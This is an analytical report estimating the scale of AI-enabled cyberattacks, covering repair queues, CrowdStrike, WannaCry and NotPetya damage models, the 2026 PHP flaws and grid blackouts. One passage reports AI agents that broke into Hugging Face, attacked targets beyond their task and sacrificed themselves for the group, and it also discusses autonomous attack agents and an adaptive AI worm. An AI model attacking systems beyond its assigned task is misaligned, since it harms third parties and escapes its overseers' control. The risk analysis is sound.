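| Independent protection | No effect | No effect on sound devices, but attackers find more faulty ones | No further effect |
| Manual fallback | Little effect | Little effect | Weakens it where sites share staff |
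| Restoration capacity | Weakens it if attackers can return before repairs finish | Little effect if attacks are spread out | Weakens it most |
| Restraint | Leaves less time to de-escalate | Brings in attackers with less to lose | May deter states, may help extortionists |

### The repair queue

Parallelism affects restoration capacity most because victims have to wait for one another.

In a hypothetical region, ten repair crews each take three days to repair one site. If an attack disables ten sites, every site is back after three days, and the total outage is 30 site-days. If an attack disables 1,000 sites, the crews repair ten every three days and finish after 300 days. The total outage is then 10 × (3 + 6 + 9 + … + 300), or 151,500 site-days. The larger attack disables 100 times as many sites but causes about 5,000 times as much outage.

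If the attacker had instead hit the same 1,000 sites ten at a time, every three days, no site would have waited for a crew, and the total would have been 3,000 site-days. The other 148,500 site-days come from hitting the sites simultaneously. In general, with *N* sites, *c* crews and *d* days per repair, the total is *d* × *N* × (*N*/*c* + 1) / 2 when the crews divide the sites evenly. For large attacks, doubling the number of sites roughly quadruples the total outage.

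A defender could reply that crews can script repairs, bring in help and start with the most urgent sites. The first two change the result a great deal:

| Attack and response | Total outage (site-days) | Last site restored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sites, 10 crews, 3 days per repair | 30 | Day 3 |
| 1,000 sites at once, same crews | 151,500 | Day 300 |
| Same attack, 100 crews | 16,500 | Day 30 |
| Same attack, 10 crews, scripts cut each repair to 3 hours | About 6,300 | Day 13 |
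| Same attack, 100 crews and scripts | About 690 | Day 2 |

Repairing the most urgent sites first reduces the total harm, although the number of site-days of outage stays the same. Suppose a day of outage at each of 100 of the 1,000 sites does ten times as much harm as a day at any other site. With the original ten crews, repairing those 100 first cuts the total harm by 42% compared with a random order. If a day of outage at those sites does 100 times as much harm, the reduction is 81%.

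A repair backlog can be anything from a nuisance to a disaster, depending on what has broken and who can fix it. A script can reinstall software, but someone has to deliver the replacement for a broken controller. Other companies lent Maersk engineers in 2017, but in a worldwide attack they would need those engineers for their own repairs.

### When failures are correlated

An attacker can most easily hit 1,000 sites at once if the sites share a weakness. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten sites fail each year, and the chance of 30 or more failing is less than one in a million. Now suppose all 1,000 sites run the same software, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone exploits a flaw in it and makes every site fail. The average is still ten failures a year, but they come from all 1,000 sites failing together once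 every 100 years on average.

With ten crews, even if all the independent failures came at once, the expected outage would be a little over 30 site-days a year. With the shared flaw, the expected outage is 1% of 151,500, or 1,515 site-days. The average number of failures is the same, but the expected outage is more than 40 times as large. An operator that looks only at how often its sites have failed would miss this difference.

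Mapping shared dependencies in advance helps with this problem, and AI can do some of the mapping. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that American officials use AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another.

### A test: CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all those running Windows. The outage was an accident, but it is a good test of the replies about repair because so many machines failed within about an hour and a half.

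Scripting did not help much with repairs at first. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but a computer that crashes while starting up cannot download a correction. Staff had to start many machines in a special mode and delete a file by hand. On encrypted machines they first needed a recovery key, and some organisations kept their keys on servers that had also crashed. Microsoft soon released a tool that automated part of the job from a USB stick, but someone still had to plug the stick into each machine.

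The supply of labour was much more flexible than in the illustration. CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows sensors, the copies of its software on customers' machines, were back online by 25 July. Some sensors never went down, so the share of crashed machines that staff had repaired was probably lower. Assuming 15 minutes per repair, 8.5 million repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or some 44,000 people working eight hours a day for six days. No single company could have sent so many technicians. The victims' own IT staff did most of the work, so the number of crews grew with the number of victims.

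Repairing the computers did not always restore the service. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most other airlines recovered much sooner. Its system for assigning crews to flights took the longest to recover, because it had fallen far behind on where everyone was and had to catch up. Managers can put urgent machines first only if they know which ones the service depends on.

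The CrowdStrike failure is reassuring about simple faults that ordinary staff can fix, but less so about attacks, because nobody had wiped the data, the cause was known within hours, and no intruder was trying to break the machines again. The published loss estimates of $1.7 billion and $5.4 billion come to about $200 and $640 per machine. NotPetya, which destroyed data, cost about $17,000 per infected computer on Halstead and Righetti's figures. The estimates cover different kinds of loss, but differences in method alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

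### Autonomous agents

The strongest claims about parallelism concern AI systems that attack without human direction. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that such systems are more dangerous than autonomous physical weapons because they can copy themselves and keep going. A robot tank that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so the result is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar also expect governments to build these agents to target electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services provides leverage. Smaller powers might want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys their leadership.

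Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought AI tools could already handle every stage of an attack except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do inside the network and does it. They thought the remaining work was to combine these tools into one system. That judgement has held up well, because the Astra models have now taken over a protected test network from start to finish.

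The comparison with tanks is overstated, though. The best AI models run on expensive specialised chips, so a swarm that seized a million home routers could run almost no more copies of itself on them. It could steal access to data centres, but their owners can cut it off. The need for these chips limits ordinary malware less, because an agent could write it once and then release it. Dubber and Lazar also recommend building "analogue redundancy" into infrastructure, meaning backups that do not depend on computers. That advice makes sense only if such backups would still work against these agents.

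In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, draws on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

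The essay does not explain how Amodei arrived at that figure. At NotPetya's cost per computer, $200 billion would correspond to about 12 million wiped machines. Conficker, which appeared in late 2008, infected about 10 million, so that reach is plausible. But Conficker did comparatively little damage because its makers never used most of its power. The cost of a swarm's attack would likewise depend on what it did with the machines it controlled. Every repair estimate above also assumes that a repaired site stays repaired, whereas a "persistent" swarm could break back in. If agents did so at half of the repaired sites, crews would have to do about twice as many repairs, and the queue would last about twice as long.

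Lee, the head of Dragos, has long said that threats to industrial systems are worse than most people realise, but not as bad as they like to imagine. In the podcast episode *OT Under Threat*, he says that operational technology (OT) now faces rare attacks with serious consequences, while IT faces frequent attacks with minor ones. He warns that serious attacks on OT will become frequent if attackers achieve scale, and says "We're not ready." In his World Economic Forum article, *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), he adds that state-backed hackers are already mapping how industrial equipment is controlled.

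Serious attacks could become more frequent without causing a catastrophe. If each one costs $100 million and they come one at a time, it would take 1,000 separate attacks to reach $100 billion. The attacks Lee warns about would amount to a catastrophe only if many happened at once or needed the same repair crews. The standardisation he describes makes simultaneous attacks more likely.

### The case for defence

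The main objection is that defenders have the same tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders more than attackers, because developers can run them on their own code and fix what they find before anyone exploits it. One fix protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker still has to break into each target. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told The Straits Times (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026) that AI helps attackers but is a more "valuable friend" to defenders.

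AI could help defenders find flaws earlier, contain attacks sooner and rebuild systems faster. Faster containment helps most against attacks that spread. A worm that starts on one computer and doubles its reach every ten minutes will have infected 64 computers after an hour, about 4,000 after two hours and nearly 17 million after four, so stopping it at two hours instead of four prevents almost all of the infections. But if AI also halves the doubling time, defenders have to react twice as fast to keep the number of victims the same. Faster rebuilding does not set off such a race unless attackers return. In the illustration, a scripted repair shortened the queue from 300 days to 13.

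CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends AI defences that constantly check for new flaws and fix them before an adversary can use them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier expects AI to find flaws in software before its makers release it, but told Transformer that this might take ten years and that "the interim is kind of scary".

Withers gives reasons why attackers might gain more than defenders. Running the best models is expensive, and a defender has to search all its systems while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Attackers can also tolerate mistakes. An attacking agent that misjudges a target can try another, but a defending agent may cause an outage itself by shutting down the wrong server. This tolerance mostly helps attackers who do not care about collateral damage.

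Finding flaws earlier also helps only those who install the fixes. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that many systems stay unpatched for months or years, and warns that industrial systems and open-source software may fall behind. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that AI has not removed the old problems of infrastructure, such as equipment that operators cannot simply switch off. Browsers and phones will probably get safer while old pumps and routers become easier targets.

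### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Defenders' best recent success involved PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the bugs went unfixed. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a team at the security company Calif built working exploits for them in 2026 with the help of AI. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which released fixes on 21 October, and a wave of mass hacking was "largely averted".

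The first attacks came before the fixes. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attempts began on 17 October, with mass activity soon after the fixes came out. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP. But the security commentator Sanabria knew of no real breaches, only successful exploitation of honeypots, decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attackers. SC Media UK reported similar findings in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

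Mass attacks were avoided partly because of early discovery and partly because the researchers with working exploits kept them private. Sanabria also credits luck. The flaws were very hard to exploit, and none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work. With the same leak and the same outdated servers, a flaw that was easier to exploit could have led to a much worse outcome. There was still some disruption, as the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their own sites. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle the question, because we would expect it if the danger was exaggerated and also if the emergency response worked.

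These bugs also show a weakness in how defenders set priorities. In 2024 it was reasonable not to fix a bug that nobody could exploit, but two years later AI had helped make it exploitable. Software makers have presumably dismissed many other bugs for the same reason, and attackers can revisit them too.

### The outages of November 2026

Hurried patching can cause failures of its own. In November 2026 a series of outages hit American airlines, banks, Microsoft, Apple and the NSA. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption". Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a count by the security company Qualys cited in The Straits Times. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive, said in the same article that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without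 full testing.

The risk of an outage grows with the number of fixes. Suppose each fix has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage. With 60 fixes in a month, the chance of at least one outage is about 0.6%. With 1,200, it is about 11%. Companies could reduce the risk by testing longer or by updating a few machines first, but either would leave most machines exposed for longer. An update sent to every machine at once can also make many of them fail together, as CrowdStrike's did.

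It is uncertain how many of the November outages came from security fixes. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a report that bank executives and NSA sources told Congress that updates to guard against AI-assisted hacking were to blame. VandeHei and Allen also concluded that most of the failures came from efforts to secure systems. But the explanations for individual outages in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) support this less clearly. Officials said new fibre-optic cables caused the halt to all American flights on 13 November by flooding an older system with data. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything".

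The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the outages were separate and that none was part of a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. If so, they are evidence that systems are fragile, not that attackers are capable. They also support a point by Arun Sundararajan, another New York University professor, who told ABC News that detection had improved dramatically but correction had not sped up as much. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems while AI keeps finding serious flaws in them.

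Defenders do not have to fix every flaw at once. Of about 100,000 flaws that became public in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%, according to Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck. Fixing the most dangerous flaws first would mean far fewer hurried updates. But experts can misjudge which flaws are dangerous, as they did when they classed the PHP bugs as safe.

The American government has been shifting its emphasis from preventing attacks to recovering from them, according to *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026). The queue of systems waiting for repair is a good reason for that shift, because spare crews and tested scripts help whether the cause is an attack or a bad update.

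### Models of the overall effect

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on how much AI helps attackers. Their method works roughly like this:

1. They described nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker each year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does, all with little or no use of AI.
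2. They chose two tests of AI hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, and estimated how each of these four factors would change as AI scores rose. Nine human experts gave estimates for one kind of attack. The researchers also had AI models play the part of experts, which let them cover more.
3. They drew random values from the estimates many times over to get a range for the expected yearly damage.

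The AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. Systems that could reliably do every task in the two tests would raise it significantly further. No single factor explained most of the increase. Because the factors multiply, if AI raised each of the four by a hypothetical 50%, the expected damage would be about five times as large.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and there are good reasons to follow that advice. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the chance of success. Those quantities matter most for the largest attacks. The simulated experts often predicted less uplift than the human experts did, and the gap grew as the AI tasks became harder. AI hacking has also improved so much since 2025 that the estimates for systems that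 pass every test may now be more relevant than the estimates for systems available then.

The models are better suited to estimating ordinary yearly losses than the size of the worst attack. Multiplying the four factors gives the same total whether 1,000 successful attacks happen over a year or on one morning, unless the estimate of damage per attack already accounts for their timing. In the repair illustration, that difference made the outage 50 times as large.

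## A worked case: a worm that destroys data worldwide

A worm is the easiest way to hit many victims at once. Its makers do not have to learn how any particular plant works, and the victims all need technicians at the same time. Halstead and Righetti also think that a destructive worm depends mainly on a powerful enough exploit, which is scarce, while attacks on infrastructure take a much wider range of skills. WannaCry and NotPetya provide enough evidence to estimate roughly what worse versions would have cost.

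### How the 2017 worms spread and what stopped them

WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA had built by 2012 and used for spying for at least five years. It attacked an old Windows file-sharing feature and gave an attacker full control of a computer over the network, without anyone clicking on anything. About 400 million computers were vulnerable to it. In early 2017 the NSA warned Microsoft about the flaws, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. Users had about two months to install the patch before WannaCry struck on 12 May, and more than three before NotPetya struck on 27 June.

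Each computer infected with WannaCry searched its local network and random internet addresses for more victims. The worm infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. Before encrypting anything, it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it continued only if it got no answer. Marcus Hutchins, who worked for the security firm Kryptos Logic, noticed the address and registered it to collect data on the worm. Copies that could reach the address then shut themselves down.

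Hutchins had not known this would happen. In *How to accidentally stop a global cyber attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), he suggests that the check was a badly designed attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sealed test environment that answers every web request, so an answer from a non-existent address is a sign that the malware is being studied. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* calls the discovery a "lucky break". Even after Hutchins registered the address, some computers lost their files because a firewall kept them from reaching it. Sophos reports that researchers stopped a few later variants by registering their addresses too.

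NotPetya's makers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80% of Ukrainian firms used. Unlike WannaCry, it spread only within local networks and not across the internet, Hutchins told TechCentral. It collected passwords from infected machines and used them to take over others, including patched ones. At one Ukrainian bank it infected 90% of the computers. It reached companies such as Maersk because their Ukrainian offices shared a network with the rest of the firm. NotPetya had no kill switch, but it did less damage than it might have because it could not leave the networks where it started.

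### The scarce ingredient

EternalBlue is an elite exploit, which Halstead and Righetti define as one that meets several criteria, including working on more than 10 million systems. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on it. Assuming a team of one to five people, Halstead and Righetti put the cost at $180,000 to $910,000. The other parts of such a worm are cheap or free, apart from the labour of putting them together. Halstead and Righetti estimate that this labour took three to 25 person-months for WannaCry. That overlaps with their range for the exploit, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that the exploit is the harder part.

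The timing is better evidence, since the only two major worms since 2009 both appeared within eleven weeks of the leak. Prices support the same conclusion. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, and if lone hackers could make them, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse. In 2016 Google offered $200,000 to anyone who could take over its Android phones knowing only the owner's phone number and email address, but received no viable entry.

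Halstead and Righetti also used an AI model to search a Google list of zero-days that attackers had used. The model found four apparent elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five from 2025, none of which came from a hobbyist or a lone criminal. Nobody outside the project has checked this classification, and the list omits exploits that are still secret.

An AI-driven worm might not need an elite exploit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a prototype that generates a different attack for each computer it targets, using open-weight language models running on machines it has already infected, so patching one flaw would not stop it. The researchers built it in an isolated virtual environment, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, so nobody knows how it would perform against real defences. It would probably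 spread more slowly than WannaCry, because many computers cannot run a capable language model and planning each attack takes time. Halstead and Righetti left such worms out of their study, so their estimates may miss part of the risk.

### WannaCry without the kill switch

Halstead and Righetti first ask what WannaCry would have cost if it had kept growing at the same rate. They assume that:

1. WannaCry had infected 230,000 computers and done $2 billion in damage when the kill switch took effect, or about $8,700 per computer.
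2. The number of infections would have gone on doubling every 1.2 hours or so.
3. None of the 400 million vulnerable computers had the patch.
4. Damage grows in step with infections.

After *h* more hours, the damage is then $2 billion × 2^(*h*/1.2). It passes $100 billion in a little under seven hours.

The table shows their results. The third column repeats the calculation, except that the worm slows down as it runs out of uninfected computers, as an epidemic does.

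| Extra hours | Infections, constant doubling | Infections, slowing as targets run out | Damage, constant doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230,000 | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 4 | 2 million | 2 million | $21 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | 23 million | $210 billion |
| 12 | 248 million | 154 million | $2.2 trillion |

Halstead and Righetti think the larger figures are too high, partly because the worm's spread would have slowed. Running out of targets would have hardly slowed it in the first eight hours, and by then the damage has passed $200 billion. Only defenders could have slowed the worm that early, by disconnecting computers and installing the patch. Halstead and Righetti expect that they would have, so they consider damage above $200 billion less plausible. A worm's makers could give defenders less warning by delaying the damage, but this would make the worm harder to write.

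They also doubt that damage grows in proportion to infections. A company that has lost 10% of its computers may have to stop work anyway, so losing the other 90% costs it less. Technicians who have learned to clean one million machines can use the same methods on the next million. Their "subjective guess" is that these effects make damage above $100 billion less plausible.

This discount may be too large, because a bigger attack also leaves fewer substitutes and fewer spare technicians, which raises the loss per victim.

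The starting figure of $8,700 per computer is also uncertain. Kryptos Logic told Congress that WannaCry may have affected one to two million systems before the kill switch, several times the usual count. If it affected 1.5 million and cost $2 billion, the damage was about $1,300 per computer. Infecting all 400 million computers would then have cost about $530 billion, rather than $3.5 trillion. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) credits the kill switch with averting up to 16 million infections. That count includes repeat infections of the same machines, though the firm thought that tens of millions of computers could have been at risk.

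### A worldwide NotPetya

Halstead and Righetti scale up two claims by Ukrainian officials about NotPetya. One came from the finance minister, who said Ukraine lost 0.5% of its GDP. If the whole world had lost the same share, the cost would have been $408 billion. They have little confidence in this figure because nobody can verify the minister's estimate.

The other claim is that NotPetya destroyed 5% of Ukraine's computers. The same share of the world's two billion computers is 100 million. Halstead and Righetti assume each costs $500 to replace and give a total of $25 billion, but 100 million times $500 is $50 billion. Both figures leave out the business that companies lose while they wait for new machines, and lost business made up most of NotPetya's estimated cost.

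### Lloyd's Bashe scenarios

*Bashe attack* (2019), which the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies produced with the insurance market Lloyd's, models a similar attack in more detail. In its scenario, ransomware arrives by email, spreads through a company's network once an employee opens the email, and forwards itself to everyone in the victims' address books. The scenario has three versions, which differ mainly in how many companies the malware infects. In the largest, the malware also deletes backups.

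| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Computers encrypted | 30 million | About 60 million | About 73 million |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect loss to suppliers and customers | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total loss | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |
| Total loss per infected company | $340,000 | $317,000 | $315,000 |

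Insurers would pay only $10 billion to $27 billion of this, Carrier Management (2019) reported.

Most of the loss comes from interrupted business. In the smallest version, cleaning up computers costs $8 billion and ransoms cost $1 billion, while lost productivity and consumption cost $50 billion. The total therefore depends heavily on how long the interruptions are assumed to last, and Halstead and Righetti could not tell what those assumptions are based on.

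The model may understate the largest attacks, because it does not seem to include a shortage of repair crews. A company should take longer to recover if it has lost its backups or is competing with 600,000 others for technicians. Yet the last row of the table shows that the loss per company is lowest in the largest version. The mix of companies may differ between versions, which could explain some of this.

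Halstead and Righetti calculate a loss of about $2,600 per encrypted computer in the larger versions. This is far below NotPetya's $17,000, and they take it as a sign that their own extrapolations are too high. But they inferred the number of computers from the number of companies. Lloyd's summary, *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*, gives 30 million devices and a total loss of $193 billion, which would be about $6,400 per device.

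The choice of cost per computer changes how far a worm has to spread to become a catastrophe:

| Cost per computer | Based on | Computers needed for $100 billion | Share of the world's two billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | NotPetya | 6 million | 0.3% |
| $8,700 | WannaCry, at $2 billion | 11 million | 0.6% |
| $2,600 | Larger Bashe versions | 38 million | 1.9% |
| $640 | CrowdStrike outage (no data destroyed), higher estimate | 156 million | 7.8% |

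At WannaCry's speed, a worm would spread from 6 million computers to 38 million in just over three hours. So the difference between the NotPetya and Bashe figures matters less than whether defenders can stop a worm on its first day.

Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst versions of the 2017 worms would have cost on the order of $100 billion. Their methods give estimates ranging from $6 billion, if WannaCry had spread for two more hours, to trillions of dollars, so the $100 billion figure rests on a judgement about which errors are largest. That judgement is reasonable, and the evidence does not support a more precise estimate.

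These estimates cover only economic damage, but a worm could also kill enough people to be a catastrophe. By the earlier calculation, disrupting about 170 hospitals, or about 3% of those in the United States, for three weeks could cause a thousand deaths. The toll would probably be lower if the hospitals were spread across the country than if they were all in one region, because most patients could go elsewhere.

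### Would it work today?

EternalBlue is no longer much of a threat. Microsoft stopped installing the old file-sharing feature it exploits by default in 2017, and said at the time that it knew of no Windows 10 computer that WannaCry had infected. Getting the same level of control over a modern system usually takes a chain of three or four exploits. Many companies also run software that watches for suspicious behaviour, such as one computer suddenly contacting thousands of others, which can catch a worm even if defenders don't know about the flaw it uses.

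For a worm released now, Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to about $150 billion. They took the upper figure from the Bashe scenarios rather than from any test of modern defences. That figure is higher than their estimate for 2017, which is odd given that they think defences have improved. They say judging those defences properly would require classified knowledge of what the best attackers can do.

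Other experts do not rule out a much larger outbreak. ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* describes a survey of 93 cybersecurity experts by the risk-modelling company CyberCube and the reinsurer Munich Re. The experts said malware infecting 10% of the world's computers would be surprising, and infecting a quarter would be shocking but possible. Even 10% is 200 million machines, nearly three times as many as in the largest Bashe scenario. The survey asked about extreme outcomes, though, and an infection that destroys no data costs far less than one that does. The experts also thought good security practices could make an organisation 50–80% less likely to suffer such an attack. They rated patching, dividing networks into separate parts and up-to-date backups as the most effective measures.

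Patching has become faster. Halstead and Righetti cite data from 2008–2014 in which half of users took around 100 days to install a patch, and they think 90% now do so within two weeks to three months for widely used software. But Anthropic reported that Mythos produced a working exploit within 31 minutes of a patch's release, and a worm that uses a zero-day leaves no time to patch. At WannaCry's rate, infections double 20 times in a day. Faster patching would therefore prevent a repeat of 2017 but do little against a worm that uses an unknown flaw, though dividing networks and keeping backups offline would still help.

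Halstead and Righetti expect AI to raise the risk of worms in the weeks and months after a more capable model comes out, because it speeds up writing exploits more than it speeds up installing patches. Defenders might start to benefit after six to 12 months, as versions that developers have checked with AI replace older software.

### How likely is it? The 2025 survey

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) how much AI would raise this risk. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the first round, in July and August 2025. A second round around the end of the year, with 17 respondents, produced the estimates of attackers' skill and willingness discussed earlier. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the research that left out its authors' own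 estimates.

The respondents had to imagine a study at the end of 2025 finding that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use AI to build elite exploits in three months of full-time work. They also had to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. The table gives the median answers from the summer survey.

| Forecast for 2026 | Experts, without the AI advance | Experts, with it | Superforecasters, without it | Superforecasters, with it |
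|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a data-destroying worm costing at least $10 billion | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups expected the AI advance to at least triple the risk, but Halstead and Righetti find their estimates of damage without that advance implausible. Past worms imply an average of about $1 billion a year since 2009, less than a tenth of either group's estimate. Part of the gap comes from very unlikely disasters. The median expert put the chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in a given year at almost 0.1%. If such a year typically cost $3 trillion, this chance alone would add about $3 billion to the expected annual damage. Few people can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, though the respondents could be right that the world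 has been lucky so far.

The comparison between scenarios may be more reliable than the dollar figures. If the true average without the advance is $1 billion a year, a three- to fivefold increase would raise it to $3–5 billion, which is within the $1–10 billion a year that Halstead and Righetti's model adds for the first major worm.

That model multiplies together attackers' skill, their willingness and the damage, and its result depends on whether AI helps with the rest of the worm as well as the exploit. With the model's estimates from before the AI advance, the yearly chance that some attacker is both able and willing is about 4%. If AI gave lone professional hackers a 25% chance of building the exploit but left their chance of managing the remaining steps at 8%, the total would rise to about 6%. If AI did those steps for them too, the total would be about 25%. The higher figure seems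 more realistic, since an AI that can write elite exploits can probably write the rest of a worm. But state hackers made serious mistakes in WannaCry, so the remaining steps are not trivial.

Each median comes from eight experts or fewer, so one or two different people could have changed the results considerably. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the research. The respondents could not discuss their answers, and nobody can score their forecasts because the study they were asked about is imaginary. The survey is good evidence that informed people see elite exploits as the main obstacle, but weak evidence for any particular probability.

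The respondents also expected the advance to take years. The median expert forecast it for 2031 and the median superforecaster for 2029, according to the research summary, though a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call these dates conservative. By mid-2026, Mythos had produced an exploit with every feature of an elite one except wide reach, because it worked only on FreeBSD, a little-used operating system. OpenAI's Astra has since reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

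The scenario also assumes a model that anyone can download and that has no safeguards. When Halstead and Righetti finished their research, no developer had released a model as capable as Mythos in that form. Most respondents thought that keeping models this capable behind safeguards would reduce the risk, as would giving defenders a four-month head start, but they disagreed about how much.

### Luck, choice and structural limits

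WannaCry did less damage than it could have because someone was lucky enough to find a kill switch, which an attacker with better code would not have left in. NotPetya's damage was limited by a choice its attackers made, and an attacker with different aims would not make the same one. The patch was a real defence, but it existed so early only because the NSA had warned Microsoft. None of these limits would have kept the damage from a better-made worm below $100 billion in 2017.

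A worm can infect only computers that have the flaws it uses, divided networks slow it down, and offline backups survive it. But 400 million computers had the flaw in 2017, and at $2,600 in damage each, infecting a tenth of them would have been enough for a catastrophe.

No worm has come close to NotPetya in the nine years since, but this is only weak evidence that modern defences work. Those defences have rarely faced a serious test, because the people with the best exploits have mostly used them to spy. In 2021 Chinese state hackers broke into tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft judged that a worm could have spread through the same flaws, but nobody released one during the ten days it took to patch 80% of the servers.

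## A worked case: a week-long blackout for 100 million people

Someone attacking an electricity grid needs to reach far fewer computers than a worm's makers aim for, but they have to be the right ones, and engineers start restoring power within minutes. In GovAI's report on the American grid, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that such an attack would cost $100 billion only if about 100 million people lost power for roughly a week. By his estimate, that is about 10,000 times the disruption that any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

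Readers can check the claim by multiplying the number of people affected by the hours they go without power. The scenario comes to 100 million × 168, or 16.8 billion person-hours. For the 2015 attack in Ukraine, the total depends on how long the average customer was without power and on whether a "customer" is a person or a household.

| Assumption about Ukraine, 2015 | Person-hours | The scenario is larger by a factor of |
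|---|---|---|
| 230,000 people for one hour | 230,000 | 73,000 |
| 230,000 people for six hours | 1.4 million | 12,000 |
| 225,000 households of 2.5 people for six hours | 3.4 million | 5,000 |

Four orders of magnitude is therefore about right. The scenario would also exceed the largest blackout in American history, which followed Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico in 2017. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that blackout at 3.4 billion customer-hours, or around 7.5 billion person-hours.

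### How a blackout spreads and how a grid restarts

A grid has to match generation to consumption at every moment and keep its voltage within limits. When a line or a power station disconnects, the others take over its share. If that pushes one of them past its limit, a protective relay disconnects it too, and the rest carry even more. In a cascading blackout, this repeats across a whole region faster than operators can respond.

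The cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. Rising voltage made generators disconnect, which pushed the voltage up further and made more disconnect. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the summary of an investigation for Europe's grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of many factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control.

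Operators can sometimes stop a cascade by cutting off some customers on purpose. The Texas grid operator did this in February 2021, when cold weather had stopped many power stations, and said afterwards that the grid had been less than five minutes from collapse.

The relays that spread a blackout also protect equipment from damage, so a cascade can cover a huge area and still be short. Restarting is the slow part, because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and fans before they can generate any. Operators begin with "black-start" units, such as hydroelectric plants, which can start unaided. These units supply small islands of the grid. Operators add power stations and customers to each island at a matching pace, then join the islands together. They can also draw power from a neighbouring grid that is still running.

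Spain drew on France and Morocco in this way, and IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) credits those connections with speeding up a restart that took 12–16 hours across the peninsula. No attacker was interfering, yet Power Peak Digest reports that the first black-start attempts failed and some lines disconnected repeatedly. Two months earlier, a faulty protection system had cut power to about 98% of Chile's population, and the grid was back to normal by nine the next morning.

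### Two routes to a week

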